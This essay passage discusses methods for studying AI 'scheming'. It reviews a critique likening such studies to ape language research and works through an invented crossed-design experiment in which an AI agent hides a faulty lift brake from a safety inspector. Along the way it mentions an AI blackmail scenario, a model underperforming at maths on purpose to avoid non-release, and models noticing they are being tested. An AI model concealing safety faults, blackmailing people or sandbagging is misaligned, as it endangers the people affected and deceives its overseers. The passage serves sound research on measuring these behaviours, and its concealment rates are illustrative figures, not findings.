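If researchers publish everything, later models may learn the scenarios from their training data and recognise them. Researchers could reduce this problem by releasing all the results but withholding some of the wordings, and letting an outside group check those in private.

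### Lessons from ape language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised studies of AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers do not want, and compared them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Many people thought a chimpanzee called Washoe had invented a phrase when she signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, but researchers rarely asked how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and funding for the field collapsed.

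Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming similarly relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions and has no clear theory of what would count as evidence. One example is the well-known story that GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA. A researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing for the model. They also object that the blackmail scenario closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, so the results are weak evidence of how often models would blackmail anyone in practice.

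The seriousness of a missing control depends on the study's purpose. If a developer claims that its model never blackmails people, a single case refutes the claim. A single success can also show that a model is capable of something difficult, if it could not have succeeded by luck. But showing that a model is inclined to misbehave requires a control, because almost any model will misbehave if the instructions push it hard enough. Claims about the effect of a factor require a control for the same reason, and an experiment that varies the factor includes one. Some of the studies that Summerfield and colleagues discuss already did this. In one, a model did worse at mathematics when it had read that scoring above 50 per cent would prevent its release than when it had not.

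Controls do not resolve the objection that the scenarios are contrived. Two artificial scenarios can produce very different rates of blackmail even if neither resembles anything that happens in an office. Milgram's comparisons had the same limitation, because he had tuned his baseline to produce high obedience.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to describing models as if they had beliefs and intentions. They compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster doesn't show that he is violent. One can reply that the helpful assistant is also a role, and the one users deal with, so its apparent aims matter. Deception is also hard to define without referring to what the deceiver believes. The dispute hardly affects an experiment that varies factors and counts actions, but it does affect how the results are explained. Anthropic, for example, had to withdraw its claim about what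 its models believed.

### A crossed design with several paraphrases

An invented experiment shows how a researcher could deal with most of these problems. An AI agent does the paperwork for a company that maintains lifts, and a manager asks it to leave a faulty brake out of a report to the safety inspector. The researcher varies three factors:

- *Authority*: the manager is online and answers the agent's messages, or has left the same request in a note and is away until tomorrow.
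- *Victim*: the file mentions "a resident" who uses the lift every day, or gives her name.
- *Colleague*: a colleague writes that the fault belongs in the report, or sends a message of the same length about formatting.

Crossing the factors gives eight versions. Pihlakas and Dagohoy crossed three factors in their shock experiment too, but with a single script. Here the researcher writes six paraphrases of the story and runs each one 100 times in every version, for a total of 4,800 runs. A ninth version, in which nobody asks the agent to hide anything, measures how often it leaves out the fault by mistake. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent conceals the fault, averaged over the paraphrases.

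| Manager | Colleague | Resident not named | Resident named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Writes about formatting | 60% | 50% |
| Online | Objects | 52% | 42% |
| Away | Writes about formatting | 48% | 38% |
| Away | Objects | 20% | 10% |

Naming the resident lowers concealment by 10 percentage points in every row, so the effect doesn't depend on the other factors. Its average over all the levels of those factors is called the *main effect*.

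The colleague's objection lowers concealment by 8 points when the manager is online and by 28 when she is away, an interaction of 20 points. A researcher who changed one factor at a time would miss this interaction, as in the example of the falsely dated contract, and would expect a rate of 30 per cent, not 10, in the bottom right cell.

The averages hide large differences between the paraphrases. The next table gives the fall in concealment, in percentage points, for each paraphrase.

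| Paraphrase | Naming the resident | Objection, manager online | Objection, manager away | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 3 | 48 | 45 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 42 | 38 |
| C | 11 | 6 | 36 | 30 |
| D | 9 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| E | 15 | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| F | 5 | 13 | 8 | −5 |
| Average | 10 | 8 | 28 | 20 |

Naming the resident reduces concealment in all six paraphrases. If the researcher treats the paraphrases as a sample of the ways to tell this story, the 95 per cent interval for the effect is about 6 to 14 points. With 100 runs per combination, chance alone would produce most of the spread between the paraphrases.

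The interaction is much less certain. Allowing for differences between paraphrases, its interval runs from about −1.5 to 41.5 points. Treating all 4,800 runs as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 15 to 25. More runs of the same paraphrases would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would only reduce the margin of error from 21.5 points to about 20. Reducing it to 10 would take about 19 paraphrases.

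The researcher might notice that paraphrases A, B and C call the colleague an engineer, while the other three call her an assistant. Perhaps the agent gives more weight to an expert's objection when it can't consult the manager. But the researcher thought of this after seeing the results, and six paraphrases can differ in many other ways. The researcher can test this explanation by writing new paraphrases and varying the colleague's job in each.

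Evaluation awareness could still explain the effect of naming the resident. After the agent has filed its report, the researcher can ask it what the task was for and compare the answers across the eight versions. If the agent mentions a test of ethics more often when the resident is named, some or all of the 10 points may come from evaluation awareness. Such answers are unreliable, so a better check is to vary the task's stated purpose as a fourth factor. The instructions would describe the task as a test of honesty, describe it as a test of office efficiency, or give no purpose. If naming the resident lowered concealment by about 10 points in all three conditions, evaluation awareness would be a less likely explanation. The fourth factor would bring the experiment to 14,400 runs.
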